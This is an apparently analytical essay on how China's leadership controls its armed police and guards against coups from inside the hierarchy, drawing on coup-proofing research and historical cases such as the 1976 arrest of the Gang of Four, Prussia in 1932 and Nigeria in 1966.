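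Local officials who want help from the armed police must now request it through what the law calls a "mission request and work coordination mechanism", which covers security at major events, sudden public disorder, counterterrorism and rescues. If a riot breaks out in a prefecture, its leaders send a request to the prefecture's armed police detachment, whose commanders decide within their own chain of command. Beijing has not published the rules on who may approve which requests. County officials probably have to go through the prefecture, since none of the county emergency plans Wuthnow examined gives them a direct channel.

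One important exception allows an armed police unit to act and report to its superiors at the same time during a major disaster or terrorist incident that seriously threatens public safety. The law does not define these terms closely, so a local commander seems to have some discretion, but a local party secretary has no right to invoke the exception for the commander.

The reform was meant to stop local abuse of the force and to shift power from the State Council to the party, in line with Xi's wider programme. It was also partly a protection against coups, because it made it harder for a rival such as Bo to build a base in the armed police. Wuthnow doubts that Xi saw an immediate threat, however, because Xi waited about five years to act. Zenz adds the more mundane reason that Beijing was already paying for most of the troops, so the reform brought command into line with the budget.

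### Slower help for local officials?

Armed police units are spread across every province mainly to help local authorities, who no longer command them. Wuthnow read about two dozen national and local emergency plans to see how this works. Some set a precise threshold. Under Shanghai's plan for railway accidents, for example, the armed police help keep order if more than three people die. Many others are vague, and either allow for calling on the force "in times of necessity" or set no threshold.

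Wuthnow expects three kinds of trouble. Requests may stall if commanders pass them up to headquarters. Local leaders may put off asking because asking shows their superiors that they have lost control. And once a unit arrives, nobody outside the force knows whether the local police may direct it against protesters or order it to shoot. These problems should be worst early in a crisis or in a small one, before leaders in Beijing take an interest.

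These predictions are reasonable, but they are based on documents and a few interviews, and nobody has published measurements of response times before and after 2018. The plans Wuthnow read dealt mostly with disasters and accidents, and he found none written specifically for social unrest. The army led the operations that included the armed police during the Wuhan epidemic in 2020 and the Zhengzhou floods in 2021, so little can be learned from these cases about how well a local request works. Wuthnow finds that the force does much the same jobs as before.

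Zenz expected the centralisation of the armed police to make local officials rely more on the ordinary police, whom they still control. This would matter little in most provinces, where the armed police only appear in emergencies, but more in Xinjiang and Tibet, where the two forces work together every day. If he is right, the reform has given local governments a reason to build up their own forces. Many local police now carry out regular armed patrols, though they have other reasons to do so, including the threat of terrorism.

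### How big is the armed police?

Published figures for the force's size range from 400,000 to 1.5 million, partly because they date from different times and partly because they include different units.

The figure of 660,000 comes from a 2006 Chinese defence white paper. News reports still used it when Beijing announced the reform in December 2017, while Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese People's Armed Police in a Time of Armed Forces Restructuring* more carefully called it the number "last reported". Zenz's estimate of 1.5 million covers the whole force before the reform, including the firefighters, border guards and others who then left. He estimates that about 800,000 of the total were internal security troops.

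Zenz checks the larger figure against the budget. If each member of the force cost 80,000 yuan a year and staff took 70 percent of the 178 billion yuan, the budget would cover about 1.55 million people. But this shows only that Beijing could have afforded that many people. If staff took half the budget, it would cover about 1.1 million.

For the period since 2018, Liu reports in *China's armed police sees leadership overhaul* that the armed police were cut from 800,000 to 400,000, while Wuthnow puts the force at "more than 500,000". The best available estimate for today's force is therefore about half a million, and 1.5 million is certainly wrong. Beijing has not published a newer official total, so the estimate could be off by 100,000 or more.

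### Where Beijing's control is strong

China's armed forces are unified. The army and the armed police answer to one commission with one chairman, and no governor or mayor can lawfully deploy them. The secret police have also been unified since about 2017. A faction that controlled the Central Military Commission would not need to win over thirty-one provincial leaders before moving troops, whereas an American president who wants to use a state's National Guard may have to meet legal conditions and face a lawsuit.

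China's security hierarchy is also unified in its appointments. A county police chief with the local party secretary's backing may defy the police bureau above, but neither has a legal right to refuse Beijing, and China has nothing like the American anti-commandeering rule. The party can replace the secretary or remove the whole police service from local government control, as it did with state security.

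"Unified" is a misleading description of daily policing in China. The minister of public security cannot appoint most county chiefs, does not pay their officers and often does not know what local police are doing. *Policing China* (Scoggins 2016), a study of front-line officers, gives the example of an officer who mends a burglary victim's broken lock in return for her calling to say that she reported the break-in by mistake. This is probably because unsolved crimes look bad on the officer's record, and a ministry that relies on such records will not learn of the crime. Beijing now depends on reports from thousands of local officials, many of whom have reasons to leave things out. Police AI systems might let it see more of this work directly.

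## How does China's leadership guard against capture from inside the hierarchy?

A faction that captured the Central Military Commission would control both China's army and its armed police. The generals and security chiefs who already work near the top are best placed to try. Chinese leaders have therefore long practised coup-proofing, which means taking measures to stop the state's own security forces from removing them.

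### A second army

Much of the research on coup-proofing began with the Middle East. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, then Hafez al-Asad ruled it for nearly thirty years. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) explains this by comparing Asad's methods with those of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family. All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, encouraged regular officers to focus on professional skills, and spent heavily on the whole system. They also built a second army beside the regular one, which is a form of counterbalancing.

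The second army only has to stop disloyal troops near the palace and the ministries, not win a civil war. Quinlivan argues that it needs the same kind of weapons as regular units, so that the army takes it seriously. It should also report to the ruler through a channel outside the defence ministry, because otherwise a plotting general could order it to stay in barracks.

Iraq's Republican Guard shows how hard such a force is to maintain. It grew from about one brigade in 1980 to twenty-eight during the war with Iran. Saddam's home town could not supply that many soldiers, so the Guard recruited from many communities. After the Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from all the other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

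### Does counterbalancing prevent coups?

The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2018) assembled data on security forces in many countries and studied sixteen coup attempts in detail. She found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced the army with other security forces. However, these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force increased the odds of an attempt in the following year.

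A rival force might defeat a coup by making plotting harder, because its officers rarely meet the army's, or by fighting back, because its members expect a new junta to disband them. In the sixteen cases, twelve of which failed, resistance mattered much more than difficulty in plotting, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's later book. Coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes it more likely. De Bruin contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

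De Bruin told Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that a new force can provoke a coup by causing resentment in the army. A simple calculation shows why this matters to a ruler:

chance of falling in a year = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk is 2 percent. If a new guard force cuts the success rate to 30 percent, the risk falls to 1.2 percent. But if the new force angers the army and doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, that year's risk rises to 2.4 percent. A ruler who expects to survive the first year may still gain from creating the force.

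The type of force seems to matter too. De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services increased the risk of a coup attempt the next year, but found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Two of the case studies fit this pattern, since Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and their rulers survived. Ghana does not fit, because Kwame Nkrumah's new presidential guard angered the army, which overthrew him in 1966.

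De Bruin admits that the apparent link between new forces and new coup attempts may run the other way, because rulers who fear a coup are more likely to create new forces. Later research makes this more plausible. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators tend to add counterweights after a failed coup, though the effect was moderate. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries and found that past coups are among the more reliable predictors of new ones. A failed coup could therefore lead to both a new guard force and another attempt.

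Other scholars doubt that counterbalancing works as De Bruin describes. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) used data from 1975 to 1999 and found nearly the opposite. Dividing the military reduced coup attempts until there were about two equally strong organisations, but further division increased attempts. There was no robust effect on whether attempts succeeded. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* argues that sophisticated coup-proofing in the Middle East and North Africa keeps rulers in office longer but leaves the underlying risk of a coup high. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wrote that his own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

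There is little reason to think that counterweights reliably deter plotters, and somewhat better evidence that they help defeat plots. A guard near the leader seems particularly useful. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) examined 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the leader were much more likely to succeed, and that independent guard units made capture much less likely. But the guard has to be loyal, and in Niger in July 2023 the presidential guard carried out the coup.

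### The chairman, the bodyguards and the garrison

China's forces are too large for a leader to fill the important posts with relatives, so the leadership relies mainly on rules and on the party's organisation.

The main rule is the chairman responsibility system, which gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission, rather than a majority of its members, the final say on military matters. A general who won over every other member still could not lawfully give an order against Xi, the chairman. Saunders argues in *PLA Watch #17* that Xi has used this system to assert his authority but has in practice continued to respect many of the army's institutional interests. Generals who manage much of the army's daily business can still build their own followings. The system also makes the chairman a more valuable target, since a faction that controlled Xi, or could convincingly issue orders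 in his name, would not need the rest of the commission.

Xi's personal safety depends on the Central Security Bureau, which guards the top leaders and Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where many of them live and work. It reports to the general office of the party's Central Committee. Early in his rule Xi moved the bureau's commander to a regional army post and promoted the deputy, according to South China Morning Post's *Is Xi Jinping protecting himself from an internal threat?*. He later chose Zhou Hongxu, an army staff officer from the north-east, to lead the bureau. Chinascope's *Central Security Bureau’s Leadership Change* describes Zhou as its first head from outside.

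The Beijing garrison protects the capital's party and state institutions. Since 2016 it has answered directly to the Central Military Commission rather than to the army's regional command (*PLA Beijing Garrison*), so a regional commander who marched on the leadership would face troops outside their authority. In March 2025 the garrison's commander, Fu Wenhua, moved to the armed police, and the post stayed empty for about ten months. It then went to Chen Yuan, who had led the armed police in Shanghai (Chinascope's *Beijing Garrison Command Filled by Armed Police Officer Amid Leadership Shake-Up*). An outsider like Chen starts with few personal followers in the unit, which makes a plot harder to organize but may also make the new commander slower to notice one among subordinates.

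### Watching the commanders

Army units at regiment level and above have both a commander and a political commissar. The two usually have equal rank and sit on the unit's party committee, which decides major questions. Someone plotting to use a regiment must therefore win over both officers or remove one. Commissars also handle promotions and political education, so they know the officers well. This makes them useful informants, but a disloyal commissar would be dangerous for the same reason.

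Discipline inspectors form another reporting chain. The commission's inspection body investigates officers for bribery and disloyalty, and its reports bypass the commanders it is investigating. In July 2026 Xi appointed Zhang Shuguang, a veteran anti-corruption officer, to run it (AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026)).

The leadership also moves commanders between posts and regions to keep them from building lasting followings. SinoInsider's *The Deeper Implications of China’s Armed Police Reform* (2018) found that of 62 provincial armed police commanders and commissars who had taken office before Xi came to power in 2012, only one was still serving by 2018. Nearly half of the posts changed hands twice between 2012 and 2017, and in June 2017 alone, Beijing replaced 15 of these officers in 14 provinces. Retirement and ordinary promotion must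 explain some of the turnover.

Rotation works against another habit of rulers, promoting people they already know and trust. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly compiled data on more than 12,000 Chinese military appointments and studied the role of personal networks under Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao. He warns that a military divided into factions may be less willing to repress protesters and more likely to join them. A leader who fills the top posts with friends may also create a faction that can act without the leader.

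### The lost counterweight

The 2018 reform denied ambitious provincial leaders and security chiefs the use of the armed police. It also made the force a weaker counterweight to the army by Quinlivan's standard of a separate chain of command, because the force no longer has a second line of command through the State Council. A faction that controlled the Central Military Commission could now order the army to move and the armed police to stay in barracks.

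It is unclear how much protection was lost. SinoInsider, an outlet hostile to the Communist Party, called the armed police's mechanised divisions a kind of "second army" in *China's Paramilitary, a 'Coup Tool,' to be Drastically Downsized* (2017), but noted that they lacked the army's heavy weapons. Quinlivan doubts that paramilitary police have ever balanced an army with such weapons. But De Bruin finds that rival forces resist coups mainly to protect their own futures. The armed police still have separate careers and traditions, so some units might oppose an army coup even if the commission ordered them not to.

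Xi seems to have judged a rival inside the party more dangerous than the army as a whole. That fits Chinese history, because party leaders and bodyguards carried out the most successful seizure of power at the top since 1949.

### October 1976

When Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976, the four remaining members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body, were evenly divided. Hua Guofeng, the premier and Mao's chosen successor, was close to Ye Jianying, an elderly marshal who was defence minister and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. Their opponents, Wang Hongwen and Zhang Chunqiao, had risen during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade-long campaign against supposed enemies within the party. Wang and Zhang belonged to the Gang of Four, along with Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and the propagandist Yao Wenyuan. The Gang controlled much of the press and had a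 large armed militia in Shanghai, but it had few allies among the generals.

Hua Guofeng and Ye Jianying did not call a meeting of the full Politburo or the Central Committee because they feared that the Gang of Four would win a vote there or learn of the plan against them. They turned instead to Wang Dongxing, who headed the party's general office and controlled the guard unit that protected the leaders, including the four.

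On the evening of 6 October, Hua called the Standing Committee to a meeting in Zhongnanhai, supposedly to discuss publishing a new volume of Mao's works. Wang Hongwen and Zhang Chunqiao came separately. Guards seized each of them on arrival, and Hua read out an order for their detention. Hua then sent for Yao, who was not a member of the committee, and guards detained him too. Others arrested Jiang at her residence in the same compound. The four arrests took about an hour, and nobody fired a shot. The Beijing garrison detained several of the group's followers elsewhere in the city, while Geng Biao, a former general, took control of the national radio and television stations with a small party of soldiers.

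The rest of the Politburo met that night at Ye's residence outside the city. They approved arrests that had already happened and named Hua chairman of both the party and the Central Military Commission. The Central Committee did not confirm this until July 1977.

The main danger was in Shanghai, where the group's supporters began to mobilise the militia. The central leadership summoned the city's leaders to Beijing one after another, without at first telling them why. By the time those still in Shanghai understood, they had lost their most senior figures and could see that neither the army nor other provinces would help. They gave up within about a week.

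Hua and Ye moved first against the four and had no authority to arrest half of the Standing Committee. The party says they stopped a plot by the four to seize power. The four certainly wanted power, and the new leaders had reason to fear them, but the arrests were themselves a seizure of power. They were not a coup, because Hua was already premier and nobody was trying to remove him.

A handful of leaders and one guard unit were enough because everyone below was used to taking orders from the top. The quick move to the radio station and the summons to Shanghai fit Singh's account, since they gave local leaders no time to coordinate a refusal. The operation also used the coup-proofing system, because the bodyguards were the only armed people close enough to all four. Hua's success did not make him secure. By 1981 Deng Xiaoping, a more experienced leader with wide support in the army and the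 party, had pushed him aside without a similar round of arrests.

### Zhou Yongkang, Bo Xilai and Wang Lijun

No later struggle in China has come as close to open force, but several security chiefs have fallen in ways that led to talk of a plot.

The best-known case began in February 2012, when Wang Lijun fled from Bo Xilai in Chongqing. Zhou Yongkang, then the Standing Committee member in charge of the police, courts and state security, was widely seen as Bo's ally. All three men went to prison, though none was charged with attempting a coup. Wang received 15 years for defection, bribery, abuse of power and bending the law. Bo received a life sentence for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, and Zhou received one in 2015 for bribery, abuse of power and deliberately leaking state secrets.

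Officials have made broader accusations outside the criminal verdicts. In its annual report in 2015, the supreme court accused Zhou and Bo of political activities outside the party's organisation. In October 2017 Liu Shiyu, then the chief securities regulator, said that Zhou, Bo and four other fallen leaders had plotted to usurp the party's leadership and seize state power. Liu published no evidence, and he made the claim while praising Xi at a party congress.

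SinoInsider states as fact that Zhou mobilised armed police in Beijing in 2012 to help Bo attempt a coup against Hu Jintao. Rumours of troop movements and gunfire spread online that March, but nobody has produced reliable evidence of the operation it describes.

The leadership regarded Zhou's influence over the security forces as a problem. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the 2009 law on the armed police was partly meant to limit his power. In 2017, two years after his conviction, party inspectors were still trying to remove his influence from the police ministry (South China Morning Post's *Why China's armed police will now only take orders from Xi*). These efforts are good evidence that Zhou had a powerful network, but weak evidence that he planned to use it to overthrow anyone.

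### Sun Lijun's circle

Sun Lijun, a vice minister of public security, had earlier run the ministry's political security work, which includes watching dissidents. The party began investigating him in April 2020 and expelled him the next year, accusing him of excessive political ambition, building a clique and trying to control key departments. In September 2022 a court convicted him of taking 646 million yuan in bribes, manipulating the stock market and illegally possessing guns. It gave him a suspended death sentence, which it said would become life in prison without parole.

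The same week, courts sentenced several alleged members of his circle, including former police chiefs of Shanghai and Chongqing, a former security chief of Jiangsu province, and Fu Zhenghua, a former justice minister and deputy police minister. If the party's account is right, one vice minister had followers in charge of the police in two of China's largest cities, even though local party committees formally appoint police chiefs.

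The official charges describe a corrupt network with political ambitions. Claims in overseas Chinese media that Sun's group planned to harm Xi go well beyond the charges, and no public evidence supports them. But outsiders cannot rule out a plot, because Sun's trial was not fully open and the party does not always publish its most serious suspicions.

### The purge of the commission

The latest purges have gone higher than any of these cases. Xi began his third term in October 2022 with six generals on the Central Military Commission, and only one remains.

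| Member in October 2022 | Main responsibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Party expelled him, September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Party expelled him, October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Lost the ministry in October 2023; party expelled him, June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Joint staff, which plans operations | Party expelled him, September 2026 |
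| Miao Hua | Political work, including commissars | Party expelled him, October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Discipline inspection | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

He Weidong and Miao Hua were removed along with seven other senior officers, including Wang Chunning, the commander of the armed police. *Thoughts on China* interprets Wang's removal as part of a broad purge of politically sensitive posts and suggests that he was vulnerable because his career had overlapped with theirs.

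The fall of Zhang Youxia was more surprising because he was widely regarded as Xi's closest military ally. Beijing announced on 24 January 2026 that he and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. In March, Xi said that nobody in the military could be disloyal to the party (Associated Press, *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption*, 2026). On 28 August the authorities removed both men from the state version of the commission (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026), and on 21 September the party expelled them. Investigators accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taking huge bribes to help others win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Military prosecutors now have the cases.

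The party elected 205 full members to the Central Committee in 2022, but only 162 attended its meeting in late October (People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026)). The committee confirmed the removal of 34 full and alternate members (星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026)). Sixteen were military officers, including Zhang Hongbing, the armed police's political commissar, and Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's personal secretary and had run the commission's general office. The armed police thus lost both its commander and its commissar within about a year.

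Two of the commission's seven seats were still filled in early November (Mann 2026, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*). Zhang Shengmin, the surviving general, is a former commissar who led the purges, according to a New York Times report described in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright 2026). He is the only serving officer on the Politburo.

### Strength, fear or corruption?

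The official explanation is corruption, which is plausible because officers in the Chinese army have bought promotions for decades. But corruption also has political effects, because an officer who paid a general for a promotion owes that general a favour. Even a ruler indifferent to bribery would worry about a general who had sold hundreds of promotions. The army's own newspaper said the expulsions of Zhang and Liu removed a political danger, as The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports.

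RUSI's *Cheka with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from a British defence institute, lists other possibilities. The generals may have plotted a coup, opposed a takeover of Taiwan, or disagreed with Xi's schedule for modernising the army. It calls the discussion a "guessing game" because China has no independent judicial process to test the charges. Nobody has published evidence of a coup plot. The quiet change of command at the Beijing garrison ten months before Zhang's fall may have been Xi's preparation to move against him, or it may have been routine rotation.

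American officials and China specialists have argued over whether Xi acted from strength or fear (Newser's *In a Surprise, Xi Ousts His Most Trusted Commander* (2026)). He may have been both strong and afraid. A weak leader could hardly have removed five of six commission members without visible resistance, but Xi would have had less reason to remove men he had chosen himself if he had felt safe.

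The purges have mixed effects on the risk of capture. They break up networks that a plotter could use, and new commanders owe their jobs to Xi. But officers who fear arrest may be more willing to risk a plot. In the earlier example, where success was worth 10 and failure minus 90, a plotter who found the status quo tolerable needed a better than 90 percent chance of success. An officer who expects arrest and values that future at minus 60 needs only a better than 30 percent chance. Such an officer would still need accomplices, and colleagues tend to avoid anyone who might be under investigation.

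The purges also leave the army with fewer experienced leaders. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many senior posts. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) finds that Xi has tighter control but that the command's readiness for war is in doubt. Quinlivan saw the same trade-off in Iraq and Syria, whose politicised armies could not use their full strength. Saunders expects Xi to promote younger generals and strengthen political work and monitoring, but suspects that controlling the army may be an "unsolvable" problem.

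A nearly empty commission is hard to turn against Xi while he is healthy, because almost nobody else on it can give orders. It would offer much less protection against capture if he died or became too ill to rule. Xi has no publicly named successor, and Zhang Shengmin would be the commission's only remaining member. As in 1976, the outcome might then depend on a few civilian leaders and on whom the guards at Zhongnanhai chose to obey.

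## Has dispersed power stopped seizures in the past?

The strongest cross-national study found in its main statistical analysis that federal democracies, whose constitutions divide power between a national government and states or provinces, have slid towards authoritarian rule about as often as other democracies. But there are few federal democracies, and some of their states have far more power than others.

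### Federal and unitary democracies since 1974

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak (2024), in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, examined every established democracy between 1974 and 2021. A country counted as established if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for at least eight consecutive years on an index of free and competitive elections from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries. Of the 105 democracies that qualified, 18 were federal and 87 were unitary, meaning that the national government holds final authority over the regions. They counted a country as backsliding if it fell well below its earlier peak on a broader V-Dem index, which also covers courts and checks on the executive, and if at least two other democracy ratings agreed.

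| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, 1974–2021 | 18 | 87 |
| Slid back | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Of those, fell into autocracy | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Among countries that became less democratic, federal ones declined somewhat further and faster on average, but those differences were not significant either. The result was the same when Kaufman and colleagues measured how much authority regions held instead of labelling countries federal or unitary.

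However, the study included so few federal countries that it could easily have missed a large effect. If only one of the 18 federal democracies had slid back (6 percent), along with the same 17 unitary ones, federalism would have looked like strong protection, but the difference would still not have been significant under Fisher's exact test, which the study used. The figures for autocracy are weaker still, because a different outcome in one federal country would move the federal rate from 50 percent to 25 or 75.

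The sample also leaves out new democracies that fell to a coup within eight years. If dispersion deters some leaders from trying to seize power, their countries look the same in the data as countries where no leader was tempted.

### Strong states in independent hands

Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism protects democracy only when two conditions are met. State governments need real powers over matters such as police, courts, elections and public services. Enough states must also be run by opposition parties, or by members of the ruling party willing to defy its leader, though how many are enough depends on each country's rules. They test this argument on the four federal democracies that became less democratic. They find that the United States met both conditions in 2020, when state officials refused to overturn the election, and that Brazil did too, while Venezuela and India met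 neither.

In Brazil, state governors command the military police, who keep order on the streets. When Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018, his allies won 13 of the 27 governorships, opposition parties won eight, and unaffiliated candidates won six. Some of the allies soon broke with him, including the governor of São Paulo, who hoped to become president himself. Bolsonaro had many supporters in the military police, and some officers joined his rallies although the law forbade it. Twenty-five governors publicly committed in 2021 to keeping the police within the law. Bolsonaro narrowly lost the election of October 2022. His supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília the following January, after his successor had taken office, and all the governors condemned the attack.

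However, a national electoral court runs Brazil's elections, not the states, and it and the supreme court quickly confirmed Bolsonaro's defeat. Kaufman and colleagues reply that Brazil's many locally rooted parties kept him from assembling the majority he needed to take over those courts. This is plausible, but it is an indirect benefit of federalism, and unitary countries can have fragmented parties too. National military commanders, who did not answer to state governors, may have mattered more. In September 2025 the supreme court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup, after former heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to join.

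Venezuela's constitution has long been federal, but the president appointed state governors until 1989. Even after voters began electing them, the states depended on the national government for almost all their money and had no control over courts or elections. Hugo Chávez, who took office in 1999, could therefore concentrate on taking control of national bodies. His allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the electoral council with loyalists. Some opposition governors and mayors used their police to protect marches against him, but these forces were no match for a National Guard of about 33,000. In 2004 the opposition won only two governorships.

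India's states have more power than Venezuela's, but the central government can override them. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) controlled five states in 2013, the year before its leader, Narendra Modi, became prime minister. By March 2018 it controlled 21 of the 29, alone or in coalition. Modi's government tried to take direct control of two states in 2016, but the Supreme Court stopped it both times. In 2019 the government abolished the statehood of Jammu and Kashmir, the only state with a Muslim majority. Opposition states slowed Modi's programme, for example by refusing to carry out a citizenship law that discriminated against Muslims, but they could not block it.

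V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without meeting the basic standards of democracy, but some specialists reject that label. If they are right, only one of the four federal countries fell into autocracy.

The four cases fit the theory, but they cannot show which condition matters more, because the United States and Brazil met both and Venezuela and India met neither. A better test would be a country where powerful states mostly support a would-be autocrat, or where weak states mostly oppose one.

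### What is known about coups

The study of federal democracies is mainly about elected leaders who weaken democracy from office. There is less evidence on whether dispersion prevents coups. The widest test of what causes coups, by Gassebner and colleagues, covers 66 factors, but none of them measures federalism or decentralisation. Its catalogue of the variables used in 42 earlier studies includes no such measure either.

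The test was otherwise thorough. Scholars had proposed so many causes of coups that a researcher could easily choose a set of variables that made a favourite cause look important. Gassebner and colleagues therefore ran more than three million regressions, which are statistical estimates of how one factor relates to coups when others are held constant. They started with a few standard factors, such as economic growth and past coups, and added every combination of up to three others. A factor passed if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero, meaning that it seemed to change the risk of a coup in the same direction nearly every time.

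Gassebner and colleagues studied 465 coup attempts, about half of them successful. Attempts were more common with slow economic growth, government crises and purges, and less common with secure property rights and democratic neighbours. The factor closest to dispersion was a country's number of separate military organisations. In the main set of regressions, 51 percent of the distribution of its estimated effect lay on one side of zero, so the effect was almost as likely to appear positive as negative. But this factor measures divisions within national forces, not the power of state governments. The paper also warns that a factor can matter even if it fails such a strict statistical test.

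### Sudden collapse and slow erosion

In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish the rapid collapse of a democracy, through a coup or the abuse of emergency powers, from slow erosion. Just Security's *The U.S. Constitution and the Risk of Democratic Backsliding*, a summary of their argument, counts roughly 75 democracies that had suffered a rapid collapse by 2005. Huq and Ginsburg consider the US Constitution a "tolerably good safeguard" against rapid collapse but a weak one against slow erosion.

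Their reasons for thinking an American coup unlikely have little to do with the states. The army, navy and other services compete with one another, which makes a joint plot hard to organise, and the president can promote, reassign or dismiss officers. Emergency law is also so flexible that a president can deal with most crises without breaking it. A leader who wants to escape democratic limits can usually get much the same result as a coup more easily by eroding those limits. If this last reason is the main one, the absence of American coups is weak evidence of how hard one would be, because would-be autocrats have had an easier option.

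The argument about emergency law is less reassuring when the threat comes from the president. Flexible powers give a president less reason to break the law, but they also provide legal cover for sending troops against opponents, as the 2025 disputes over the National Guard showed. Huq and Ginsburg concede that if a president and the military wanted the same thing, the result could be indistinguishable from military rule. They doubt such an alliance would form, partly because military bases and contracts bring money to many congressional districts, which gives the armed forces their own ties to Congress.

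Their conclusion rests on legal reasoning and comparisons with other countries. The United States has never had a successful national coup, so its own history cannot show which safeguard, if any, has prevented one.

### Prussia, July 1932

Germany's Weimar Republic is a harder test, because its largest state, Prussia, had a powerful police force and a government opposed to the national leadership. Prussia had about 38 million people, roughly three-fifths of the German population. Its police numbered about 90,000, while the peace treaty after the First World War limited the national army to 100,000. Franz von Papen, the conservative who became Germany's chancellor in June 1932, wanted to remove Prussia's Social Democratic leader, Otto Braun.

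Braun was already in a weak position because his coalition had lost its majority in the April 1932 state election. The Nazis and Communists held more than half the seats between them but would not govern together, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers.

On 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, a Prussian city next to Hamburg, led to street fighting in which 18 people died. Papen used the violence as a reason to act, and three days after the march he told Prussia's ministers that President Paul von Hindenburg had made him commissioner for the state by emergency decree. The decree relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president use force against a state that failed in its legal duties and take emergency measures to restore order. A second decree put the defence minister, and therefore the army, in charge of Berlin and the surrounding province.

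Prussia's interior minister, Carl Severing, said he would yield only to force. Soldiers arrested the head of the Berlin police, his deputy and the commander of the uniformed officers, then released them once they agreed to give up their posts. That evening Papen's new police chief came to Severing's office with a few officers, and Severing left. The police did not fight, and the unions did not call a general strike.

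Historians still argue about whether resistance could have worked. About six million Germans were unemployed, so employers could easily have replaced strikers. The army had heavier weapons than the police, and many police officers had little sympathy for the Social Democrats. The decree also made resistance look illegal. A police commander who fought for Braun would have been disobeying a popular president without knowing whether other commanders would do the same. Many Social Democrats preferred to rely on the courts and on the national election eleven days away.

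Prussia sued, and in October 1932 the constitutional court ruled that Hindenburg could temporarily put a commissioner in charge of the state's administration but could not remove its ministers from office. By then Papen had replaced many senior officials and police chiefs, and the ministers won back little more than their titles. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry and its police. Göring soon added about 50,000 auxiliaries, mostly from Nazi paramilitary groups. In March the Nazis used emergency powers again to take over the police in the remaining states, and a new law remade the state parliaments to match that month's national election results.

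Prussia seems to have met both of Kaufman and colleagues' conditions in 1932, since it had strong powers and opponents of the national leadership ran it. It lost its police anyway because the national government could replace its leaders by decree. This suggests a third condition, that the centre must have no lawful way to dismiss a state's government. The case also shows the danger of uneven dispersion, since a faction that captured one of Germany's seventeen states gained control of most of the country's police.

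The American states are better protected in this respect because the federal government apparently cannot remove their officials, even in an emergency. Landau and colleagues contrast this with Russia, where the president can legally remove governors under certain conditions, and with Argentina, where the national government has often intervened in the provinces under a clause that lets it protect their republican form of government.

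A similar clause in the US Constitution guarantees every state "a Republican Form of Government". Congress relied on it after the Civil War to put most of the defeated Southern states under military rule. The Supreme Court has long treated the clause as a matter for the elected branches, so judges might not stop a president and Congress that misused it together.

### Nigeria, January 1966

The Nigerian coup attempt of January 1966, Luttwak's example of plotters who overextended themselves, shows that dispersion can hinder a coup and still achieve little. Nigeria then had four regions, each with its own premier and capital. A group of officers led by several majors planned to strike the federal leadership in Lagos and the regional governments on the same night.

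| City | What happened |
|---|---|
| Kaduna (North) | Plotters killed the premier, Ahmadu Bello, and took control |
| Lagos (federal capital) | Plotters killed the prime minister, but the army's commander escaped and rallied troops against them |
| Ibadan (West) | Plotters killed the premier but did not hold the city |
| Enugu (East) | The premier survived, and the plotters did not take control |
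| Benin City (Mid-West) | The premier survived, and the plotters did not take control |

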